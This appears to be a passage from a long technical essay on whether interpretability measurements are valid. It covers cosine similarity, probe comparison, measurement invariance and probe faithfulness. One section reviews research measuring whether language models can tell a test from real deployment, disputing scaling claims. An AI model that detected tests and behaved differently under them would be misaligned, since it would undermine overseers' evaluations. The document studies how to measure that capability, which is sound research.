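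Training on predictions alone may not settle the geometry, even with enough data. Under Lee and Kondor's result, described earlier, two networks with identical outputs have last hidden states that differ only by an invertible matrix and perhaps a shift, but real networks only have *nearly* identical outputs. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that nearly identical outputs do not guarantee this relation between hidden states. Its construction gives all unembeddings the same length and points each input's hidden state most closely at its correct label. A second network has the labels in a different arrangement, so "cat" might be next to "dog" in one network and next to "lorry" in the other. As the unembeddings get longer, the top label gets nearly all the probability in both networks and the difference between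 their predictions shrinks towards zero, but no matrix turns one set of hidden states into the other.

Nielsen and colleagues also found that image classifiers with similar performance can have dissimilar hidden states. In synthetic experiments, wider networks learned more similar hidden states, so the problem may be smaller in large models. But accurate predictions alone don't determine which classes have a high cosine similarity. The cosine in a particular trained network reflects the penalties and normalisation used in training as well as what the data had in common.

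### Inner products chosen for a purpose

Instead of restricting the coordinates, one can replace the dot product. For a symmetric matrix M that gives every nonzero vector a positive squared length, define

cos_M(u, v) = u^T M v / (√(u^T M u) √(v^T M v))

The ordinary cosine has M equal to the identity matrix. If M comes from the network or the data and changes along with the coordinates, the two changes cancel and cos_M stays the same.

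Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch proposed one such choice in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023). They call two concepts *causally separable* if each can vary without the other, as a word's gender and its language can. A *causal inner product* is one that makes such concepts orthogonal. In practice, they set M to the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembeddings. Since they represent a concept by a difference of unembeddings, such as "queen" minus "king", adding the same vector to every unembedding doesn't change the inner product of two concepts. Stretching the unembeddings doesn't change it either, because the covariance matrix stretches too.

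Lee and colleagues say the main theoretical gain is that this inner product unifies three ideas of linear representation: word pairs for a concept share a direction, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. The theory covers only the last layer. Park, Choe and Veitch found that separable concepts were nearly orthogonal in LLaMA-2, but random vectors in high-dimensional spaces are too. With 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors is typically around 1/√4096, or 0.016. Lee and colleagues cite a later finding that rescaling by the covariance can itself make random vectors nearly orthogonal. A high cosine between "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" is therefore better evidence that the pairs share a gender direction than a cosine near zero is that gender and language are independent.

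When comparing two probes, the relevant question is usually whether one will work where the other does. The ordinary cosine can answer this in simple cases. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) considers a probe for shape that researchers train on red objects and test on blue ones. Let u_red be the mean hidden state of red squares minus that of red circles, and define u_blue the same way for blue objects. If a difference-of-means probe uses u_red on blue objects, its average outputs for squares and circles differ by u_red·u_blue. Dividing this gap by the standard deviation of the outputs within a class gives cos(u_red, u_blue) × |u_blue|/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the hidden states along u_red within a class. If σ is the same in every direction, a probe that uses u_blue has a separation of |u_blue|/σ, and the cosine is the fraction of it that the probe trained on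 red objects keeps.

In real networks, hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports fewer than 100 effective dimensions in hidden states with 8,192 entries. Two probes may differ greatly in directions along which the data hardly vary, which lowers their cosine similarity but barely affects their outputs. The paper therefore sets M to the covariance matrix Σ of the hidden states in the test data and calls the result the *Mahalanobis cosine similarity*.

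The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' outputs, because w_A^T Σ w_B is the covariance between them. Suppose two probes have the weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their ordinary cosine is 0. If the first entry of the hidden states has variance 9, the second has variance 1 and the two are uncorrelated, the weighted cosine is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1), or 0.8. The outputs are strongly correlated because both depend mostly on the first entry. The weighted cosine stays the same when we describe the same hidden states in other coordinates and adjust the weights to match, because the outputs don't change.

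Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, tested the measure on 24 datasets. They trained logistic probes on each dataset and measured how well a probe's cosine with the probe trained on a target dataset predicted the first probe's AUROC on that target. The table gives the R² of a straight-line fit.

| Task and model | Weighted cosine | Ordinary cosine |
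|---|---|---|
| Truth, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.980 | 0.441 |
| Truth, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.935 | 0.530 |
| Truth, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.994 | 0.656 |
| Gender, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.976 | 0.723 |
| General language tasks, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.936 | 0.057 |

They can also explain the straight line. Let s be the gap between the two classes' average outputs, divided by the standard deviation within a class. If the classes are equally common and the outputs in each are normally distributed, the AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. When the best possible probe separates the classes very well, the weighted cosine with that probe is close to s/√(4 + s²). For s = 1, 2 and 3, the AUROC is 0.76, 0.92 and 0.98, and the cosine is 0.45, 0.71 and 0.83. Both flatten as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives a nearly straight line.

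The fit gets worse when these conditions fail. R² fell to 0.79 when the reference was a difference of means instead of a logistic probe. In simulations, it also fell when one class was rare or when even the best probe separated the classes poorly. Computing the weighted cosine requires labelled examples from the new dataset, and anyone who has those could measure the AUROC directly. The weighted cosine is therefore more useful for explaining why some probes transfer than for predicting how well they do.

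A high weighted cosine doesn't show that two probes measure the same attribute. In restaurant reviews where food and service agree 90% of the time, a perfect food score and a perfect service score have a correlation of 0.8. Weighted cosine describes how similar two probes' outputs are on one dataset, and it can change with the dataset.

### Does similarity behave like an angle?

Even a unique cosine could be the wrong kind of number for measuring similarity. A distance is a *metric* if it satisfies the axioms in the table. The table shows whether they hold for 1 − cosine, a common way to turn cosine into a distance, and for the angle itself.

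| Axiom | 1 − cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Everything is at distance 0 from itself | holds | holds |
| Different things are more than 0 apart | only if they differ in direction | only if they differ in direction |
| The distance from a to b equals that from b to a | holds | holds |
| The distance from a to c is at most that from a to b plus that from b to c | fails | holds |

The last axiom is the *triangle inequality*, which 1 − cosine violates. For vectors at 0°, 45° and 90°, 1 − cosine is about 0.29 for each 45° step, or 0.59 in total, but it is 1 between the first and last vectors. This happens because, as Bouhsine sets out, 1 − cosine is half the *square* of the straight-line distance between vectors of length 1. The square root of 1 − cosine does satisfy the axiom.

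For three vectors a, b and c, the cosines of two pairs limit the cosine of the third pair, because each cosine fixes an angle. If cos(a, b) and cos(b, c) are both 0.8, the two angles are about 36.9°, so a and c are at most about 73.7° apart and their cosine is at least 0.28. If both cosines are 0.9, the third is at least 0.62.

In *Features of Similarity* (1977), Amos Tversky argued that human judgments of similarity break the metric axioms. The people he tested tended to judge a less prominent country more similar to a prominent one than the reverse, as with North Korea and China. Against the triangle inequality he gave an example rather than an experiment: Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was similar to the Soviet Union politically, but Jamaica and the Soviet Union were hardly similar at all. Tversky proposed that people compare features instead of distances:

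similarity of a to b = θ × (shared features) − α × (features only a has) − β × (features only b has)

Suppose North Korea and China share 5 features, and people can think of 2 more for North Korea and 6 more for China. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the similarity of North Korea to China is 5 − 1.6 − 1.2 = 2.2. In the other direction it is 5 − 4.8 − 0.4 = −0.2. (The numbers are invented.)

Violations of symmetry are a more serious problem for cosine than violations of the triangle inequality. If people reliably judge a more similar to b than b to a, no rescaling of a cosine can reproduce that, because cosine is symmetric. The order of distances alone can never show that the triangle inequality fails, because we can always rescale the distances between different things to lie between 1 and 2 without changing their order, and any two of them then add up to at least as much as a third. Cosines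 can even reproduce *any* symmetric ranking of pairs if there are at least as many dimensions as things to compare, because vectors exist for any set of sufficiently small pairwise cosines. This guarantee does not hold for 50,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions, but the limit on which rankings cosines can reproduce is still much looser than the triangle inequality makes it seem.

Aida Nematzadeh, Stephan Meylan and Thomas Griffiths tested word vectors against word associations in *Evaluating Vector-Space Models of Word Representation* (2017). Researchers collect these associations by asking people for the first word that another word brings to mind. Associations are often asymmetric, and they can easily violate the triangle inequality. For example, people associate "asteroid" with "belt" and "belt" with "buckle", but not "asteroid" with "buckle". Two popular kinds of word vector, word2vec and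 GloVe, could not capture important patterns in these data because distances must be symmetric and satisfy the triangle inequality. A model that describes words by their probabilities under different topics reproduced the asymmetry, at least qualitatively.

Association is not the same as similarity. People associate asteroids with belts, for example, but an asteroid does not resemble a belt. The result therefore counts against cosine as a measure of association more than as a measure of similarity. It is also a failure of the cosine and not necessarily of the vectors, because a softmax over their dot products gives the probability of b given a, which generally differs from the probability of a given b.

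### What does a cosine of 0.8 mean?

People rate the similarity of two sentences fairly consistently when the order of the sentences doesn't matter much, and encoders specialise in this task. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) compared the cosines of six encoders with human ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, of 1,379 sentence pairs. The table gives each encoder's rank correlation with the ratings, the share of pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8, and how many of those pairs people also rated at least 0.8.

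| Encoder | Rank correlation | Cosine at least 0.8 | Of these, rated at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| paraphrase-mpnet | 0.861 | 26.1% | 67.2% |
| all-MiniLM | 0.819 | 26.9% | 63.9% |
| all-mpnet | 0.813 | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| bge-base | 0.859 | 41.8% | 52.3% |
| e5-base | 0.864 | 82.6% | 29.6% |
| gte-base | 0.854 | 84.5% | 29.0% |

The encoders order the pairs about equally well, but the same cosine corresponds to very different human ratings depending on the encoder. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.70 to 0.76 for the first three encoders, 0.63 for bge-base, and 0.19 to 0.21 for e5-base and gte-base. One of those last two, whose values are furthest from the ratings, has the highest rank correlation of all the encoders.

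The usual way of training such encoders helps to explain this. The loss for a text q with a matching text p is

−log [exp(cos(q, p)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(q, t)/τ)]

where the sum runs over p and a set of non-matching texts t, and τ is a constant called the temperature. Adding 0.3 to every cosine in this formula would change nothing, so the loss depends only on the differences between cosines. Tacheny notes that e5 used a temperature of 0.01. A lead of just 0.05 then multiplies the odds of the matching text by exp(5), or about 148, so an encoder can do very well while all its cosines stay high. Training on cosines may make them unique, as Bouhsine argues, but it doesn't make 0.8 mean "very similar".

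Tacheny then used 5,749 other pairs to fit an increasing function for each encoder that converts its cosines into predicted ratings. With an S-shaped function, 80% to 85% of the pairs with predicted ratings of at least 0.8 had actual ratings that high, for every encoder. Two more flexible functions gave similar results. But the calibration did not carry over to two datasets that other people had rated under different instructions. For all-mpnet, it increased the average gap between scores and ratings from about 0.04 to 0.11 on one dataset and 0.14 on the other. The encoders still agreed with one another much better than before calibration, so the calibrated scores reflect one group's ratings rather than similarity in general.

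These results support an imperfect *ordinal* scale for each encoder separately. If cosines and ratings were roughly normally distributed, rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.86 would mean that the encoder and the raters disagree about which of two pairs is more similar in one of every five or six comparisons. Two encoders disagree on 8.0% to 14.8% of such comparisons, and rescaling their scores with any increasing function can't remove these disagreements. The results don't support claims about differences or ratios, such as that one pair is twice as similar as another. Calibrated scores don't support such claims either, because nobody has shown that the steps on the raters' scale are equal. For the same reason, a higher average cosine in one group of pairs doesn't establish that the group is more similar on average.

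A cosine of 0 isn't a natural zero point for similarity. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) found that the cosines between the input vectors of tokens are mostly above zero in almost all the models it examined. In the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa, they averaged 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.07, so two tokens with a cosine of 0 would be unusually dissimilar for that model, not merely unrelated.

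The errors cosine makes in ranking pairs can also be systematic. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) tested BERT, a language model from 2018, on pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". Experts had labelled whether the word has the same meaning in both. Among pairs with the same label, the cosine between the word's two hidden states was lower for more frequent words, even after the researchers controlled for the number of meanings a word has. They also classified a pair as having the same meaning if its cosine was above 0.8, the threshold that worked best in training. In the tenth of examples with the most frequent words, the experts had labelled 54% of pairs as having the same meaning, but this rule labelled only 25% that way.

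A likely reason is that BERT's hidden states for a frequent word are more spread out. Across 39,621 words, the logarithm of a word's frequency had a correlation of 0.62 with the size of the smallest ball containing ten of its hidden states. Frequency is a nuisance attribute for cosine, much as food was for the service probe. A calibration like Tacheny's cannot correct for frequency, because it gives two pairs with the same cosine the same score however common their words are. When Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues added frequency to cosine as a predictor of human ratings on another dataset, the share of variance explained rose only from 44.3% to 44.6%.

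## Does the score stay the same when the prompts, the data or the context change?

Two studies reached different conclusions about whether larger language models are better at telling a test from ordinary use. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, probed 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and concluded that they are. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, probed 11 models and found no such pattern. In the Gemma 2 family, the AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. In the Qwen2.5 family, it rose, fell and partly recovered.

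At every layer, both studies took the difference of means between test and deployment prompts as a direction, and they reported the best layer's AUROC on 400 other prompts. This score depends on the prompts used to compute the direction, the 400 prompts used for scoring and the input format, as well as on the model, though both studies treat it as a property of the model. Chaudhary and colleagues found, for example, that GPT-OSS-20B's score was substantially higher with its default chat template than with two alternatives.

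### How much of the variance belongs to the network?

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and others set out in 1972, treats each choice of prompts, data or context as a *facet* of the measurement and is used to estimate how much each facet contributes to the variance of the scores. Suppose we score several models using several batches of test items and several *framings*, which are passages that present a task as a test or as ordinary use. Each score is the overall mean plus the effects of the model, the framing and the batch, and their interactions.

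A framing that adds 0.05 to every model's score has an effect of its own but doesn't change which model comes first. A framing that raises the scores of small models and lowers those of large ones interacts with the model, and it can reverse the ranking. The coefficient for ranking models therefore counts only the interactions with the model as error:

Eρ² = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘ𝓌/k + σ²ₘᵢ/n + σ²ᵣ/(kn))

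Here σ²ₘ is the variance between models, σ²ₘ𝓌 is the variance from the model-by-framing interaction, σ²ₘᵢ is the variance from the model-by-item interaction, and σ²ᵣ is the remaining variance. The study averages over k framings and n batches of items. A coefficient of 1 means that new framings and items would not change the comparison between models, and 0.8 is a conventional minimum.

Suppose the four variances are 4, 12, 1 and 3. With one framing and one batch, the coefficient is 4/(4 + 12 + 1 + 3), or 0.20. Using a hundred batches with the same framing raises it only to 0.25, because the framing variance of 12 stays in the denominator. Using twelve framings with a single batch raises it to 4/(4 + 1 + 1 + 0.25), or 0.64.

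### Thirty-six framings of one test

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Valentin Noël applied this theory to evaluation awareness. Noël wrote six framings that announce a test and six that suggest deployment, and put the same task text in each. Each of the 36 test-deployment pairs gives one direction per layer. The score is the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer, on the 400 items that the two earlier studies used. The table gives the scores of four Qwen2.5 models for three pairs that share one test framing, which describes a trial under human supervision.

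| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a live task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Service answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Awareness would appear to grow with size if a researcher used only the first framing, and to shrink if they used only the last. Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative.

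Correlations over four models are fragile, and the −0.82 comes entirely from the smallest model. But the slopes are not just noise from the choice of items. When Noël split the items into halves and computed every slope on each half, the two sets of slopes correlated at 0.78, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.87 for the full set of items. The score also discards the sign of the separation, so an AUROC of 0.3 counts as much as one of 0.7, even though a direction with an AUROC of 0.3 tends to rank deployment prompts as more test-like than test prompts.

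The directions also depend on the framing. Two directions from the same pair of framings, computed on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995. Two directions from different pairs had a cosine of only 0.37, an angle of about 68°. The first cosine is so high partly because identical task text largely cancels in the subtraction. Even a single task gave a cosine of 0.99 with the full direction, whereas with Manek's prompts, whose wording varies from one item to the next, a single item gave only 0.14. The low cosine between different pairs matters more, because it shows that each direction contains a great deal that is specific to the passages Noël wrote.

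Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. With one framing and one sample of items, the coefficient was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, and unlimited framings with the same items would raise it to 0.541, so a good comparison would need more of both. By the formula above, the 0.021 figure means that the model-by-framing variance is about 47 times the variance between models. A study would therefore need nearly 190 framings to reach 0.8, even with unlimited items. Noël's more optimistic estimate is nine framings, which assumes that the real differences between models are as large as the differences in their published scores.

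Noël wrote 12 versions of the procedure that all fit the published descriptions but differed in details those descriptions leave out, such as which tokens to average over. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance.

### Does this settle the dispute?

Noël attributes the opposite signs of the two earlier studies to their choice of prompts, and notes that both published correlations lie within the range of the 36 correlations. This is weak evidence, since a range from −0.99 to +0.94 contains almost any correlation. Chaudhary and colleagues and Manek also describe what appears to be the same synthetic set of 203 contrasting items. Their models differ more clearly. Chaudhary and colleagues left out the Qwen family because its scores looked anomalous. The results in their appendix do not rise with size for Qwen either, so the two studies roughly agree on that family.

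Noël also found that the positive trend reported by Chaudhary and colleagues holds after one correction. Choosing the best of many layers inflates every score, but subtracting that inflation lowers the correlation with size only from 0.60 to 0.56. Manek's other main result, that the best layer moves from late to early as models grow, is in more doubt, though not refuted. Resampling the items moved the best layer across 26% of the network's depth in the median model, and up to 83%, but the shift Manek reports within Qwen is larger, from 97% of the depth to 2%. Whether awareness grows with size remains open, and neither study's trend can be attributed to the models until it is repeated under other framings.

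Noël's work is a preprint, and the figure of 0.8% rests on four small models from one family. In two further families, with models of up to 32 billion parameters, the correlations again had both signs, but the model's share of the variance rose as high as 13%, and in one family 83% of the framings gave a positive trend. Noël also designed the framings to differ. Researchers who all wrote similar prompts would get more consistent scores, though they would still not know what those prompts had contributed. And the claim is only about this way of estimating awareness. A model could represent perfectly well that it is being tested while this score fails to rank it. (The 400 items have a nuisance attribute as well. The test items are multiple-choice questions and the deployment items are real requests, so word counts alone separate them with an AUROC of 0.993.)

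Averaging over framings removes one source of error, but a score can also be stable because it reflects the measuring procedure and not the model. In *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) had models repeatedly rewrite each token of a text from their own predictions, given its neighbours. The spread of a single changed token depended on the number of neighbours shown, and one precise regularity in this relationship was the same in all 19 models. Vera Zúñiga concludes that the regularity comes from the procedure. The paper proposes varying the procedure with the model fixed, then the model with the procedure fixed, to see which scores change. This test applies equally to linear probes.

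### Building a score from a declared population

To prevent this problem, Wilam (2026) argues in *Calibrated concept profiles* that a reading counts as a measurement only if it comes with a stated population of inputs, a unit, evidence that it reflects the model's response, and, for comparisons over training, the smallest change it can detect. The paper demonstrates this approach on individual neurons, rather than directions, in OpenCoder-1.5B, a small model trained on code.

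The *calibrated concept profile* compares each neuron's responses to two sets of prompts. For Python's `for` loop, one set contains such loops, and the other contains the word "for" in another role, such as in a comment or a variable name. The surrounding code, including names, length and neighbouring statements, follows the rates in about 253,000 real Python files. A neuron's entry in the profile is its average response to the first set minus its average response to the second, divided by its standard deviation on ordinary code at the same kind of position. An entry of 2 therefore means that the neuron's average response is two of these standard deviations higher for the loop than for the word in other roles.

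Wilam generates all the prompts twice, with fresh surroundings, and uses the distance between the two profiles as a unit of noise:

d = √(2(1 − cos))

The median cosine was 0.986, so d was about 0.17. Nine checks come before any use of the profile. Two of them test against a null (data that should contain no concept), and failing either one rules out using the profile. Failing any of the other seven only limits the claims that can be made.

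| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Do two draws of prompts agree? | median cosine 0.986 |
| How many prompts are enough? | median 56 of 720 |
| Does prompt length matter? | strongly for eight kinds of statement |
| Does the mix of surroundings matter? | yes, a median shift of 2.34 noise units |
| Are the error intervals wide enough? | too narrow for 33 of 188 constructs |
| Do both sets have the same neighbouring statements? | no, for all eight constructs tested |
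| Does a profile survive scrambled labels? | no, as it should be, for all 31 constructs tested |
| Do two halves of one set give a profile? | no, as it should be, for the same 31 |
| Does the minimum allowed standard deviation matter? | hardly, at most 0.035 noise units |

The result for the mix of surroundings resembles Noël's. Changing the proportions of the surroundings alters the profile more than redrawing the prompts does, so the profile describes the model together with a population of code. Wilam states the population so that others can at least reproduce it. The unit of noise is also somewhat too small, because both draws of prompts use the same eight basic shapes for each construct.

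The evidence covers one small model and one programming language. Python's grammar determines whether a "for" is a loop, but there is no comparable rule for whether a prompt is a test, so a declared population for evaluation awareness would be much harder to write. The method also compares profiles neuron by neuron within one architecture, so it can follow a model through training but doesn't compare models of different sizes, which is what the dispute is about.

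### Equal attribute, equal score

A stable ranking of networks is one requirement. Another is that a score mean the same thing for different kinds of input. Psychologists call a test *measurement invariant* across groups if people with the same level of the attribute have the same distribution of scores in every group. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems tests designed for humans, quotes Meredith's definition from 1993:

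F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

where F is the distribution of the score X, ξ is the level of the attribute and g is the group. For comparing averages, it is enough that the *expected* score is the same. For probes, the groups can be languages, subject matters or stages of a conversation.

Suppose the expected sentiment score of a review is a + bξ, where ξ is how favourable the review is. In English a = 1 and b = 2, and in Hausa a = 0 and b = 2. Reviews with ξ = 1 then score 3 on average in English and 2 in Hausa. Because b is the same, score differences within one language can be compared with those within the other, which psychologists call *metric invariance*, but the two languages' average scores cannot be compared. If b were zero in Hausa, the expected score would not change with sentiment, and if b were negative, more favourable Hausa reviews would score lower on average. Computing an AUROC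 separately in each language would reveal a zero or negative b, but not a difference in a. That kind of offset made the truth probe discussed earlier misclassify statements about cities.

The relevant groups may also be ones that nobody recorded. *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (2026) looks for hidden groups in questionnaire data, because cultural differences in how people respond may not follow nationality or language.

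### Languages and subject matters

A direction must be reproducible within each language before it can be compared between languages. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, collected 100 pairs of pleased and annoyed messages in each of English, Hausa and Yoruba. They computed a sentiment direction from each half of the topics and took the cosine between the two. Across four models, the average cosine was 0.74 to 0.87 for English, 0.59 to 0.76 for Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba. Probes predicted sentiment better than chance in all three languages. In the model with the lowest cosine for Yoruba, 0.10, the probe's accuracy was 62.5%.

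Unreliable estimates of a direction can look like a difference between languages. If r is the cosine between the directions estimated from two halves of a sample, the standard correction gives a reliability of R = 2r/(1 + r) for the full sample. The expected cosine between two estimated directions is the true cosine times √(R₁R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are their reliabilities. With r = 0.8 for English and 0.1 for Yoruba, the reliabilities are 0.89 and 0.18. Even if both languages had the same sentiment direction, the expected cosine between the estimates would be about 0.40.

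The source of the text also matters. In Hausa and Yoruba, directions from native writing had a median cosine of 0.34 with directions from human translations of the English messages. Unreliability in the directions probably explains part of this gap. But a high cosine between halves doesn't establish what a direction measures. For one model on Yoruba, Said and colleagues found a layer where the halves had a cosine of 0.94, but the direction was almost exactly the direction of sentence length.

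A probe can also work in some languages and fail in others. *Geometric Representations of African Languages* (2026) used English as the reference for a probe that sorts entities into four types. At layer 19 of a Gemma model, the probe's accuracy was 71% for Danish, 61% for Swahili and 26% for Yoruba (chance is 25%). At layer 59, it was at most 32% for all three, so a comparison of languages at one layer may not hold at another.

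Truth probes also transfer to some subjects and fail on others. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on different factual quizzes worked on one another's questions, but that most pairs of tasks had nearly orthogonal directions and little transfer. The paper counts any cosine below 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, which is a loose standard, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60°. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, a probe trained on lies told in situations that called for lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, so it tended to rank false statements as more truthful than true ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that the reversal on negated statements, described earlier, depends on the layer. For a probe trained on simple affirmative statements, the reversal was almost complete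 from layer 4 to layer 10 and gone in the middle layers.

These failures don't show that the networks lack a common truth direction. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* trained a probe on all its domains together, and the probe did well on every one.

### Has the instrument changed, or the attribute?

A thermometer that reads 20 °C in the morning and 25 °C at noon may be faulty, or the room may have warmed up. Similarly, a change in a score violates invariance only if the attribute it is meant to measure has stayed the same. Checking this requires evidence about the attribute that doesn't come from the score.

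*Latent Undertow* (2026) found that ordinary misspellings sharply rotate the hidden state at the misspelt token, and that the effect fades over the following tokens. If a typo changes the output of a probe for intent but not how the model interprets the user's intent, the probe is measuring intent less accurately.

Another useful test is to retrain the probe in the new setting, which can show whether the information is still present. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studied probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. The probes lost much of their accuracy on unfamiliar tasks, especially those with long answers, but probes trained on each task separately still did well. The hidden states therefore still contained the information, but its relation to them had changed. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) also fits a separate truth probe for each language, so it can't show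 whether one score is comparable across languages.

One can also assume that the measure stays the same and attribute a change in score to what is being measured. *Double Trouble* (2026) compares the English vectors of models trained only on English with those of models trained on English and a second language. After aligning the models' coordinates, it finds that an English concept can move towards either end of a contrast, such as individual versus collective, depending on the second language. This is a change in the concept only if the contrast means the same thing in both models, which alignment alone can't guarantee.

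Conversations are the hardest case. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a logistic probe on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. They summarised its scores by a margin:

margin = Σ [s(correct answer) − s(incorrect answer)]

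If the correct answer to a question scores 2 and the incorrect one −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the two scores swap, it adds −3. The margin therefore reflects reversals, but it would not change if both scores rose by the same amount.

When a user announced an "opposite day" and the conversation included two deliberately wrong answers, the probe's margin for unrelated science questions became negative. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned which answer was *expected*, so they added opposite-day prompts to its training data. They then replayed a conversation in which a model comes to claim spiritual powers. The new probe's margin stayed roughly the same for general questions but became negative for questions about chakras, the energy centres of some spiritual traditions. A conversation about the model's own consciousness had the same effect on questions about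 consciousness, although the "factual" answers to those questions are more debatable.

Gemma's answers changed too. Its accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on the chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions. A conversation can't change the facts about chakras, so the probe failed if it is supposed to measure whether an answer is true. But if it is supposed to measure what the model currently treats as the correct answer, that probably did change, and the probe's output changed with it.

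Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role rather than changing its beliefs. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they are conscious, the scores switched back and forth with the speaker. Stories that were plainly fiction changed the scores much less, and replaying another model's conversation changed them about as much as a conversation the model had itself. These results fit role-play, but the study covers only a few conversations and concepts and doesn't identify the mechanism.

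One of their results does suggest a problem with the probing method. They also tried contrast-consistent search, which trains a truth probe without labels. In long conversations, its probes did not reliably identify the correct answers even to general questions, though these answers had not changed. The model still answered nearly all of these questions correctly, and the logistic probe still separated correct from incorrect answers in the same conversations.

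## Must the network use the information for the score to be faithful?

Like a thermometer, a probe can be faithful even if nothing uses what it measures. But when people claim that a network *represents* sentiment, they are usually trying to explain what the network does, and information that doesn't affect the network's behaviour can't explain it.

The probe output for the sarcastic review can be read as a claim about the text, about what the network treats as true, or about what the network encodes. The first claim needs no evidence that the network uses the information, but the second does. Whether the third does depends on what "encodes" means. If it means only that a linear probe can recover the attribute, held-out accuracy against a suitable baseline is enough. If it means "represents" in the sense used by philosophers of cognitive science, accuracy covers only part of what the claim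 requires.

### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding starts from the explanations that researchers give. Suppose BERT, trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and somebody suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. To evaluate this suggestion, we need to know what it would be for BERT to represent a word as a verb. Harding proposes three criteria for the hidden states that a network computes on a task to represent a property of the inputs:

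1. *Information.* The hidden states carry information about the property.
2. *Use.* The network uses that information to perform the task.
3. *Misrepresentation.* It is possible, at least in principle, for a hidden state to get the property wrong.

Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. Use helps explain why a network succeeds, and misrepresentation why it fails.

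A probe can test for information. For the other two criteria, Harding uses the probe to define two interventions on the hidden states, called *ablate* and *correct*. With a linear probe, one simple way to carry them out is to replace h by

h′ = h − ((s(h) − t) / |w|²) w

This makes the probe output exactly t and changes nothing perpendicular to w. Researchers can ablate the property by setting t to 0 for every input, so that a logistic probe gives both labels a probability of one half. If the network then does worse at its task, it probably used the information. Researchers can also correct the property on inputs that the probe gets wrong, by choosing a t on the right side of zero, and test whether the network does better on them.

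The sarcastic review had the hidden state (2, 1), and the probe had w = (1, 1) and b = −1, so its output was 2. Ablation moves the hidden state to (1, 0), and correction with t = −2 moves it to (0, −1). Suppose the network originally predicts that the reviewer gave five stars. If it predicts two after the correction, the hidden state probably represented the sarcasm as praise, and the probe's output correctly reflected that. If it still predicts five, the mistake may have been only in the probe.

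The most accurate probe is therefore not always the best one for studying representation. It might output the right label by finding some other trace of sarcasm in the hidden state, and so hide the network's error.

The results of both interventions also depend on the task. A network may use sentiment to predict a star rating but not to count words, so the claim that it "uses sentiment" is incomplete without a specified task.

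### Relations that the network can exploit

Other claims are about relations between hidden states, such as the distances between words in a sentence's tree or between years on a curve. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, the philosopher Fintan Mallory argues that vectors form a *structural representation* only if relations among them correspond to relations among the things they represent, and the network has operations that use those relations. The correspondence alone can be useful, because small errors in a vector then cause only small errors in what it represents. But on this view it does not make the distances themselves represent anything.

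Mallory originally required a partial isomorphism, which pairs vectors and things one to one, but now agrees with the philosopher Corey Maley that a homomorphism is enough. Measurement theory places a similar condition on a score, except that Mallory's mapping runs from vectors to things instead of from things to numbers. The direction matters for "120 seconds" and "2 minutes", which are the same duration but have different hidden states. That difference counted against distance as a measure of time, but for Mallory it only makes the two vectors redundant.

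Transformers have an operation that can exploit relations between vectors. An *attention head*, the component that moves information between positions in a text, decides how much position i takes from position j by computing

aᵢⱼ = (Qhᵢ)·(Khⱼ)

where Q and K are learned matrices. Because this dot product depends on a pair of hidden states, relations between them can affect the rest of the computation. Mallory contrasts this with recurrent networks, which compress the text read so far into one vector and have no operation for comparing two words' vectors.

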